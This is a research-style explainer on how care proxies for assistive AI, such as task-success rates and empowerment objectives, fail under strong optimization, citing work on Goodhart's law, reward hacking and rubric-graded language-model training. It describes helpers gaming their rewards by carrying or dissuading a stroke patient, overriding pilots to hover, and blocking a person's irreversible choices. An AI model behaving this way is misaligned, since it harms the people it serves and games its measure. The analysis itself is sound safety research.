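# How Objectives Meant to Make AI Care About People Fail Under Strong Optimization

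## Stand-ins for caring, and how targets fail when pursued hard

Assistive agents are computer programs, sometimes with a robot body, that act for somebody's benefit. Some steady a patient's arm during therapy, while others write code for programmers or answer medical questions. Ideally, such an agent would care about the person it helps. Nobody knows how to express caring as an instruction a machine can follow, so designers pick something the machine can calculate, such as the share of tasks that succeed, and build the agent to maximize it. A *care proxy* is a measurable quantity that an agent maximizes in place of caring about someone.

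Designers need a number because training adjusts an agent's behavior thousands or millions of times, and every adjustment needs a score. A person's good is hard to score because part of it shows up years later, such as whether she can live alone, part of it only she can judge, and some of it she would struggle to put into words. The proxy covers only what a sensor or a grader can assess today. That may be enough while the agent is weak or has few options. A strong optimizer searches through far more behaviors, and some of those it finds will score well without helping the person. A *Goodhart failure* occurs when pushing a proxy higher stops improving, or worsens, what it stood for.

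### A person relearning to walk

Suppose a woman is relearning to walk after a stroke. Several times a day she sets out from her bed for the kitchen, and without help she gets there half the time. A household robot (the *helper*) assists her (the *beneficiary*). The robot's designers reward it for the share of her intended trips that end in the kitchen.

The helper could move the chair and roll up the rug so that she walks there more often. It could carry her, which succeeds every time but gives her legs no exercise. Or it could talk her out of going on days when her legs are bad, since a trip she no longer intends cannot count as a failure. All three raise the proxy, but clearing the path, which is what her therapist would want, raises it least.

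Carrying has a close counterpart in real clinics. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, describe people with partial spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy walking in a stiffly controlled gait-training robot than in therapy where humans helped them by hand. The field calls this slacking, which Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. He knows of only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison therapy, and one of them used an early gait robot whose control did not actively counter slacking. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, explain how slacking can go undetected. If the robot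 sets its help by the tracking error, it makes up for whatever effort the patient withdraws, and the error stays small.

### The decision problem in symbols

Researchers usually model a helper's situation as a *Markov decision process*. It has sets of states and actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the helper acts, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the walking example, a state records where she stands, where the furniture is and how strong her legs are. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters, such as how tired she is, has to be part of the state.

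*Reward* is the number the helper collects at each step. A *policy*, written π, is its rule of conduct: for every state, the probability with which it takes each action. The value of a policy is the total reward the helper can expect from following it, with later reward shrunk by the discount factor:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the helper counts reward. A discount factor γ sets a soft horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the choice of γ can determine whether the helper carries her. Suppose a step is a day and the robot goes back to the clinic after 30 days. If it carries her, she reaches the kitchen every time while it is there and 20% of the time after it leaves. If it only clears the path, she reaches the kitchen 60% of the time while it is there and, with stronger legs, 90% of the time after it leaves. With γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten days,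 the total discounted reward is 9.7 for carrying and 6.1 for clearing the path. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of about a hundred days, it is 41 for carrying and 82 for clearing the path. If the robot never leaves, carrying earns the full reward every day, so no horizon is long enough to make clearing the path the better choice.

### Four families of care proxy

*Empowerment* rewards the helper for keeping the person's options open, measured by how much her own actions can determine what happens next. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for assistance because inferring a person's goal is hard when there are many possible goals or when the possible goals are unknown. In *inverse planning*, the helper infers the person's goal by working out which goal would make her actions sensible, then pursues it. *Inequity aversion* subtracts a penalty from the helper's own payoff for differences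 between that payoff and those of others. *Rewards for effects on others* are given to the helper for changing what another agent does or for raising another agent's reward.

In each family, the designer must also decide whose options, goals or payoffs count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one user can take control away from a *bystander*, someone the helper affects but does not serve.

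### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the idea into four mechanisms. Here, G stands for the goal and M for the proxy.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise in the measure. If M is G plus an error, then choosing the highest M selects partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error. Say the helper tests many exercise plans for a day each. True gains in walking distance follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 meters and a standard deviation of 10, and the test error follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. A plan that tests at 80 meters will deliver 65 on average, because half of its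 30-meter lead over the mean was luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind unavoidable, since every inexact measure has it. It is also mild, because the plan that tested at 80 is still the best choice and the overestimate can be corrected. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that we "just use Bayes" to correct it.

The mildness depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, M = G + error, to show that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. In a simpler case, the distance sensor fails at random on one plan in a thousand and reads 500 meters. That plan goes to the top of the list, but its expected true gain is only the average, 50.

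With *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose m minutes of daily practice bring a benefit of m − m²/120. A clinic that has only seen patients practice for 10 to 30 minutes will see the benefit climb from about 9 to 22.5, almost in a straight line, and conclude that more minutes are better. But the benefit peaks at 60 minutes, and a helper that maximizes minutes will continue past 120, where the benefit falls to zero and then turns negative. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this case, where the fitted curve was too simple, from one where the process itself changes past some boundary, as the relationship between wind speed and height does above the atmospheric boundary layer.

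*Causal* Goodhart happens when the helper intervenes in a way that raises M without raising G. Among patients without a robot, strong legs cause successful trips, so the two rise together. Suppose strength test scores rise 4 points for every 10-point rise in success. Carrying the woman lifts her success from 50% to 100%, so the old correlation predicts a 20-point gain in strength, but her legs get no stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length in language models. Length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer, in which case selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. Talking the woman out of her trips is also a causal failure. It is an example of *beneficiary tampering*, which means raising the proxy by changing the person instead of serving them.

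*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Suppose an insurer pays the robot's maker $10 per completed trip, and the woman walks five trips of 20 meters a day. The maker starts logging every 5 meters as a trip. The count rises from 5 to 20 and the daily payment from $50 to $200, while she still walks 100 meters. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed them. The second party could also be the helper itself, if training has left it with aims that differ from its designers'. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for models capable of them.

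These mechanisms often occur together. A helper that carries the patient can also be exploiting a sensor error, and the designer cannot tell from the proxy alone which mechanisms are present.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a test that does not depend on the mechanism. Take two reward functions, the true one and the proxy, with values J₁ and J₂. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

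J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy never lowers the true value. The walking helper's reward functions are hackable because switching from clearing the path to carrying raises the success share and lowers her recovery.

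Their example is a cleaning robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

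Even the safe cases are fragile. If the robot can act at random, a worse policy can score higher on the attic-and-bedroom proxy than a better one. Always cleaning only the attic has a proxy value and a true value of 1, while cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all stationary policies, meaning all rules that assign action probabilities to states, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a flat slope over the space of those frequencies. If two slopes point in even slightly different directions, some direction leads up one and down the other, and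 any set of policies with volume contains two policies separated by a small step in that direction. Keeping only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not prevent this, because both sets still have volume.

With a finite list of policies, though, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But to find such a proxy, the designer would have to know how the true reward ranks the policies, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a proxy.

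So almost no proxy is safe to optimize without limit over an unrestricted set of behaviors. This result is weaker than it may sound, because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of behaviors, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach it. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Some errors in a proxy are also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives the wrong value everywhere but does no harm, since it ranks everything correctly.

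### Over-optimization in language models

Finding out how often training does find the bad policies takes experiments. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to answer medical and science questions. A cheap model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and that grade was the reward. Every 20 training steps, the researchers had a stronger model from another company grade answers to a separate set of questions.

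On the medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores from both judges rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but harshness alone would lower its scores throughout training rather than make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. Dropping a random part of the rubric at each step reduced the science decline from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best.

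These models are small and their grader is weak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a better grader, which gave far fewer undeserved credits, but the medical answers still got worse. Top-tier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics goes to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to checking that it is correct or leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance causes the decline, though their evidence is correlational and they trained each configuration only once.

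## Empowerment: helping by widening what a person can do

Empowerment began as a motive for robots with no task. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single number that could rank situations for any creature or machine, whatever its body or later tasks. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. The board game Othello has a similar quantity called mobility, the number of moves open to a player, and players with more mobility do better on average.

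Counting the available actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues turned instead to the theory of communication and treated the world as a noisy telephone line. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and the message arrives as whatever its sensors register after the last one. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this line: the most information, in bits, that the actions can carry into the later state. From a state s, it equals

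𝓔(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

A is the action sequence, S′ is the state n steps later, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are. The second measures the variety that remains once the actions are known, which is due to noise. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among the action sequences.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) works out the case without noise, where each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest, at log₂ k, when all k reachable states are equally likely. If the woman relearning to walk can get from her bed to any of four rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits. From the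 end of a narrow dead-end corridor, it can reach only six cells, or 2.6 bits.

Now suppose that on half her trips the woman tires and sits down on a chair in the hall, whichever room she was heading for. Where she ends up then depends on her choice only half the time, and her empowerment drops to 1 bit. A helper that steadied her so that she always arrived would bring it back to 2 bits, while one that only opened a fifth room would raise it to 1.16 bits. A robot that carries her on a fixed schedule leaves her with zero bits. But if it carries her wherever she points, she has the full 2 bits for as long as the robot stays, because pointing is an action.

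### From the robot's options to the person's

Early work mostly had agents maximize their own empowerment. A simulated pole-balancing agent, for example, keeps the pole upright without being told to, because that position gives it the most control. Salge and Polani (2017) proposed in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot should also maximize the empowerment of the human next to it. They added a third quantity, the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot that keeps this capacity high stays within the human's reach and reacts predictably.

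In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a human's path but doesn't harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, since the human can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the human and gets in the way. If the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. Salge and Polani offered these simulations as a proof of principle and meant empowerment to guide a robot alongside its main job.

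### Empowerment against goal inference

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training objective and tested it with people. They added the person's empowerment to whatever reward the helper already had:

R = R_original + c · 𝓔_person

R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the empowerment term.

The first test was a gridworld in which a simulated person heads straight for a goal cell that the helper cannot see. Blocks too heavy for the person to move stand in the way, and the helper can move them one cell at a time. The empowerment helper samples 1,000 possible futures and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The goal-inference helper, used for comparison, keeps a probability for each candidate goal and updates it after every step the person takes. A trial fails if the person has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.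 The table gives the success rates over 100 trials and the mean number of steps in successful trials.

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
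| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

In every failure of goal inference, the helper is wrong or unsure about the goal and moves a block on top of it. The person walks up to the block and waits, which gives the helper no new evidence, so the block stays where it is. A helper maximizing empowerment would move the block, since it occupies a cell the person could otherwise reach. A real person might point or shout, so the simulation probably makes goal inference look worse than it would be in a kitchen. But with the person in the center, the empowerment helper took two and a half times as many steps as a helper that knew the goal, and goal inference did better than empowerment when the list of candidate goals was short and correct.

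In the second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override their inputs when it rated them much worse than the best alternative. It received data on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags' position. Du and colleagues trained one version of the copilot with a reward for landing at the site and another with the same reward plus an empowerment bonus. Each person flew 50 rounds with each version, without knowing how they differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated their control over the craft higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

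True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus used a substitute. From each state, the program simulated ten random flights and measured the variance of their final positions. Random disturbances can raise this variance just as control can. Because the player and copilot steer the same craft, the variance measures how steerable the craft is, regardless of who is steering. The bonus made the craft slower and steadier, but players gave up some use of the side thrusters. Tests with simulated pilots suggest that the bonus helps with some weaknesses more than others. It raised the landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time, but made no real difference for one that kept repeating its last action (38.4% without, 37.3% with). The study is good evidence for adding a small steerability bonus to a reward for landing, but not for making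 empowerment the whole objective. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot hovered instead of landing.

### Counting choices

Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator to try out the person's possible actions. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn from watching alone. They measure the other agent's choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the agent can reach in n steps, *entropic choice* is the entropy of its state n steps later, and *immediate choice* is the entropy of its next action.

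In a world without noise, entropic choice equals empowerment computed with the agent's actual behavior instead of the best possible mix of actions. With noise, the two differ. If the woman who tires on half her trips chooses evenly among the four rooms, her entropic choice is 2 bits. It would also be 2 bits if she never tired, because the chair in the hall adds as much variety as the missed rooms take away. A helper maximizing entropic choice would therefore gain nothing by keeping her from tiring. Doing so would reduce her discrete choice from five places to four.

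The simpler measures still did well in games. In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and a helper rewarded for the other agent's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, helpers trained this way protected the agent being chased better than helpers trained on that agent's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because helpers receive the choice signal at every step, whereas captures are rare.

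They also found that when the apple lay in a dead end, a helper with a short look-ahead blocked the other agent from entering, because a dead end offers few choices. A longer look-ahead fixed this problem. In the same maze, a helper using Du and colleagues' method blocked the entrance at look-aheads of 3 and 12 steps but not at 1, so looking further ahead did not fix the problem for that method.

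### Measuring the control people actually use

Empowerment in the original sense assumes the best possible use of a person's actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces that with the person's real behavior. *Effective empowerment* is the same quantity computed under the way the person actually behaves, not the best way they could:

𝓔(π_H, π_R) = E[Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

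Here π_H is the person's policy, π_R is the helper's policy, and aₜ is the person's action at time t. The state s⁺ is the one reached a random number of steps later, about ten on average if γ is 0.9. Because of the sum, the helper gets credit for control the person will have later as well as now.

Suppose the woman makes a single choice among the four rooms, without noise. If she goes to the kitchen half the time, the bathroom a quarter of the time and the other two rooms an eighth of the time each, her effective empowerment is 1.75 bits instead of 2. If she only ever goes to the kitchen, it is zero, even though the other rooms are open to her. Unlocking a garden door she never uses raises her empowerment but not her effective empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the older quantity *potential* empowerment. They compare maximizing it to hiking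 to a mountain's peak, where all the trails begin, and maximizing effective empowerment to hiking down those trails.

To estimate effective empowerment, the helper has to know how much likelier a later state becomes once the person has acted. Predicting whole future states is hard when a state is an image, so the 2024 method uses *contrastive learning*. It trains neural networks to pick out the state that really followed a given moment from a batch of states that followed other moments. One network receives the current state, the helper's action and the person's action. Another receives the same information without the person's action. Each learns to score a later state by the logarithm of how much likelier it is than usual, up to a constant. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves

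log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

plus a constant that does not affect which policy is best. Say a person standing in the hall has a 40% chance of being in the kitchen a little later, and an 80% chance once she has turned left. If she does end up there, the difference is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the helper receives that as its reward. The method needs neither a simulator nor a list of goals, but the helper must be able to observe what the person does.

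On the gridworld with two blocks, this helper ended up about as good as Du and colleagues' but learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, it did much better than theirs, which did worse than a helper acting at random. The harder test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's place. The scores are rewards from the game.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random helper |
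|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In these tests, which involved no real people, effective empowerment beats the random helper, the most informative comparison, by 21% to 40%. The reward-inference helper barely matches the random helper in two kitchens and does far worse in the third, so the results are little evidence of how well a good goal-inference helper would do.

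### When empowerment guarantees reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also contains what it describes as the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. Let J be the reward the person can expect, averaged over all the reward functions she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that she is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that she takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the reward she can expect after taking it. With β = 0 she acts at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably she picks the best action. Then, for γ close enough to 1,

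√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) · √𝓔

The proof first shows that an action cannot reveal more about the distant future than it reveals about the person's goal. Over a very long horizon, a single action hardly changes the distant future by itself. It carries information about that future because it reveals her goal, which determines where she will spend her time. The second step uses the assumption that she is Boltzmann-rational. If her actions made no difference to her reward, she would act at random and reveal nothing, so if her actions are informative, some must lead to more reward than others.

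With β = 10 and information in natural-logarithm units, raising 𝓔 from 1 to 4 lifts the guaranteed minimum for J from 0.27 to 0.54. Her actual average reward could still fall from 0.8 to 0.6 at the same time without contradicting the theorem, so the pair can still be hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

The theorem also rests on two assumptions about the world. The first is that the person's reward function is a set of weights drawn uniformly at random, so every state is equally likely to matter to her. In the woman's house, the spot behind the sofa would be as likely a goal as the bathroom. If a model of the house has 100 positions and she cares about five of them, a helper can improve the average by clearing the way to the other 95. The paper notes that the argument can work for other distributions of goals if the objective includes a correction favoring the more likely states. But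 the designer then has to know which goals are likely, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

The second assumption, *ergodicity*, is that some combination of behaviors can reach every state from the starting point. The proof uses a stronger version, that the person's long-run pattern of life does not depend on her current state. This version fails if anything cannot be undone, such as a second stroke or the sale of her house.

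### What later work has added

Ji and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for an agent's own potential empowerment, but it depends on an even spread of goals. In a world with finitely many states and no favored direction among the possible rewards, potential empowerment puts a lower bound on how well the agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later. If the rewards are unevenly distributed, a highly empowered state may allow no adaptation at all. With continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit while the achievable gain in reward shrinks toward zero. For instance, a thermostat with 1,024 distinguishable settings between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees gives its owner 10 bits of control, but she cannot feel the difference between the settings.

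Other papers apply empowerment to new settings or measure it differently. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the 2024 theorem to language model agents and lists Boltzmann rationality as an assumption alongside the other two. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to fill in predictable text and leave the design decisions to the programmer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures what bystanders lose by the drop in their effective empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals instead of by channel capacity.

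Scale was another obstacle. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) partly removes it for agents that maximize their own empowerment. The method estimates a state's potential empowerment from how many distinguishable skills the agent can carry out from there, and a second policy seeks out the states that score highest. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, these agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The researchers counted only changes to the agent's inventory as outcomes. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment through a skill that lowers its own health. A helper's designer has to make the same choice about another person's outcomes. If the woman's blood pressure counts as an outcome, the robot is rewarded for giving her more ways to raise it.

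## Why empowerment helpers resist commitment

People often have to give up some options to get what they want. A couple who buy a house, for example, cannot spend the same savings on a trip around the world. Empowerment measures the options a person has, and using one adds nothing to the measure. It is therefore highest just before an irreversible choice, so a helper that maximizes empowerment scores higher by delaying that choice.

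### A hall with eight doors

Suppose a person stands in a hall with eight doors, each leading to a room with no way out. From the hall she can get to eight places, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Inside a room it is log₂ 1 = 0. One of the rooms is her goal, and the helper earns 10, once, when she reaches it. There are 100 steps left and no discounting. Under the objective that Du and colleagues used, R_original + c · 𝓔_person, the helper's totals are:

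Letting her in: 10 + c · 0 · 100 = 10

Blocking the door: 0 + c · 3 · 100 = 300c

So the helper blocks the door once c, the weight on empowerment, exceeds 10/300 = 1/30. If it gets no reward when she reaches her goal, it blocks the door at any weight above zero.

In general, blocking pays when

c > G / (T · Δ)

where G is the reward for the goal, T is the number of steps left and Δ is the number of bits she loses per step by choosing. With 1,000 steps left, the threshold falls to 1/300, so here a longer horizon makes the failure worse. The threshold is higher if the goal keeps paying. At 10 for every step she spends in the room, it is 10/3 whatever the horizon. It is also higher if she can undo the choice. If the room had a way out and cost her only a tenth of a bit per step, c would have to exceed 1. The helper that Franzmeyer and colleagues saw blocking a dead end was a mild case of this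 kind. An agent can walk back out of a dead end, which is presumably why a longer look-ahead fixed the problem.

If the helper can choose when to open the door, any positive weight is enough to make it hold her in the hall until the last step, because it then gets both the bits and the 10 for reaching the goal. Discounting doesn't reliably prevent this. In a game without an end and with γ = 0.99, waiting one more step adds 3c and reduces the value of the goal from 10 to 9.9, so the helper does better by waiting if c is above 1/30. The same comparison applies at every step, so the helper never opens the door.

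These calculations treat all eight doors as open to the person, even though the helper will stop her at whichever one she tries, because the designer computed empowerment as if the helper would not interfere. If the measure accounted for the blocking, the hall would also be worth nothing. The helper would then have no reason to keep her there permanently, though it could still gain by making her wait.

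### Why a firm decision scores zero

Effective empowerment, the version in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, depends on how the person actually behaves, and this gives it a second way to fail. At each step it measures the information that her action a carries about a later state s⁺:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s⁺, s) ≤ H(a | s)

The inequality holds because an entropy cannot be negative. The information her action gives an observer about the future cannot exceed the observer's uncertainty about the action before seeing it. If an observer who knows the current state can predict her action with certainty, her effective empowerment is zero, however many options she has.

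In the hall, a person who is equally likely to try each door scores 3 bits. A person who is 90% sure of one door, with the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining seven, scores 0.75 bits, and a person who is certain scores 0. A helper that could talk the second person back into complete indecision would gain 2.25 bits for every step she stayed undecided.

The bound depends on what an observer can predict from the state, so a firm but hidden decision can still score well. If the helper doesn't know which door a person wants, her first move toward one of them is informative. Once she has announced her choice or is halfway to the door, her remaining steps carry almost no information. The helper therefore loses reward when she makes her wishes clear. The paper's Overcooked experiments used a simulated cook with a fixed policy, so they could not show whether a helper would learn to create doubt.

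The simplest of Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures, immediate choice, is the entropy of an agent's next action given its current state, H(a | s). An agent that has settled on one action in each state scores zero, while an agent that moves at random gets the highest score, even if its movements lead nowhere.

### The hovering copilot

The clearest experimental sign of the first failure comes from the spacecraft-landing game. Du and colleagues tried weights on empowerment between 0.00001 and 10 with simulated pilots. The best landing rates came at 0.001, which they then used with human pilots. Raising the weight made the copilot focus more on keeping the craft stable, and when the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

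The bonus rewarded a wide spread of final positions across simulated random flights. A craft in mid-air can drift in many directions, but one on the ground can barely move, so the copilot loses the bonus by landing. The simulations also didn't account for which moves the copilot would block, so the craft still counted as steerable while the copilot was preventing anyone from steering it down.

At the small weight, by contrast, players agreed less strongly with the bonus than without it that the copilot often overrode useful controls (4.5 against 5.35 on the seven-point scale), though this difference was not significant after correction. The bonus thus seems to have made the copilot less intrusive at one weight and far more intrusive at another, as one would expect of a Goodhart failure. However, the evidence is from a single game, and the bonus only approximates empowerment, so its weights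 cannot be compared with the 1/30 in the hall.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* identifies the same conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. Its example is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer options for where to go on vacation. An assistant should not try to prevent that. Suppose a couple chooses among 16 destinations each year with equal probability, which is 4 bits, and a baby reduces the choice to four destinations, or 2 bits. The objective counts this as a loss of 2 bits a year until the child is older. A child also brings new choices, such as names and schools, so the total depends on which outcomes the designer counts, but the objective does not take into account that the couple wanted a child.

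The paper's theorem linking empowerment to reward does not rule out this resistance to commitment, because it assumes that the person can reach any state given unlimited time, and an irreversible choice can make some states unreachable.

### The dispute over long-term empowerment

Jacob Cannell made an ambitious case for empowerment in an online essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things as means to them, such as wealth, health and knowledge. An AI that gives people more of these things would be doing what they want, whatever their values, without needing a detailed model of those values. Cannell argues that as the discount factor approaches 1, the plan that maximizes a person's power becomes the same as the plan that best serves her own values. He therefore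 expects empowerment to be unusually resistant to Goodhart failures.

Several readers objected in the comments. Charlie Steiner wrote that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, since using it might mean spending it. It would also gain by persuading him to want power for its own sake. Stephen Zhao pointed to tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree, all of whom choose to have fewer options for a while. He cited the hovering copilot as evidence that the problem is real. JenniferRM described someone who lives happily for 500 years, decides that is enough and wants to die.

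Another commenter imagined a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different outcome, so the channel from actions to outcomes has enormous capacity. But the person can't tell which action leads to which outcome, so they can't steer toward what they want. The commenter added that people sometimes prefer to limit their own power, for instance so they can't destroy the sun with a typo.

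Cannell conceded part of the point about spending. In his replies under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he wrote that empowerment is a good bound only on the long-term part of what people value, beyond some reasonable cutoff. For the short term, he would have the AI learn people's values directly, which he expected to be much easier than learning long-term ones. He also thought that many apparent sacrifices are exchanges. The submarine trip costs money but brings knowledge and a story to tell, which are also forms of power. That leaves a few true exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone.

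He answered that the copilot game is too short. A real pilot has limited fuel and a life after landing. Suppose hovering is worth 3 bits a step but the fuel lasts 20 steps, while landing leaves the pilot with 1 bit a step for the next 1,000 steps. Hovering brings 60 bits and landing brings 1,000, so a far-sighted copilot would land. He is right about the copilot, because landing leads to more options in the long run. But in the hall with eight doors, the chosen room never leads anywhere else, so a longer horizon only strengthens the helper's reason to block it.

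Cannell disputed that empowerment gives the wrong answer for the person who wants to die. He expects any successfully aligned AI to prevent suicide, because nearly everyone who wants to die would rather have their suffering removed if that were possible. That argument fits despair caused by illness better than it fits JenniferRM's case, in which the person isn't obviously suffering. Another reader noted that several countries allow euthanasia.

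The reply about the long term also requires someone to choose a cutoff for how far ahead the helper looks. Zhao argued that with a short cutoff the helper is shortsighted, like the copilot, and with a long one it never lets people spend their money. A fixed number of years creates odd cases just before and after the cutoff, and he doubted that it would be easy to build one that adjusts to the situation.

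A further difficulty is that many commitments are themselves long-term. Any sensible cutoff would leave an expensive meal to learned values, but it would leave having a child to empowerment, because a child changes the parents' options for decades. Cannell comes close to accepting this when he writes that an AI empowering a narrow group of specific people might seek to end reproduction, though he expects the problem to fade if the AI empowers humanity in general. He could instead let learned values decide about children as well, but then the helper would need the detailed model of long-term values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

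### Measuring power by attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed to keep the helper ignorant of the person's actual goal but to measure her power differently. They revised the proposal in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. A goal g is any set of states that someone might want to bring about. For each possible goal, the helper asks how likely the person would be to attain it if she had it:

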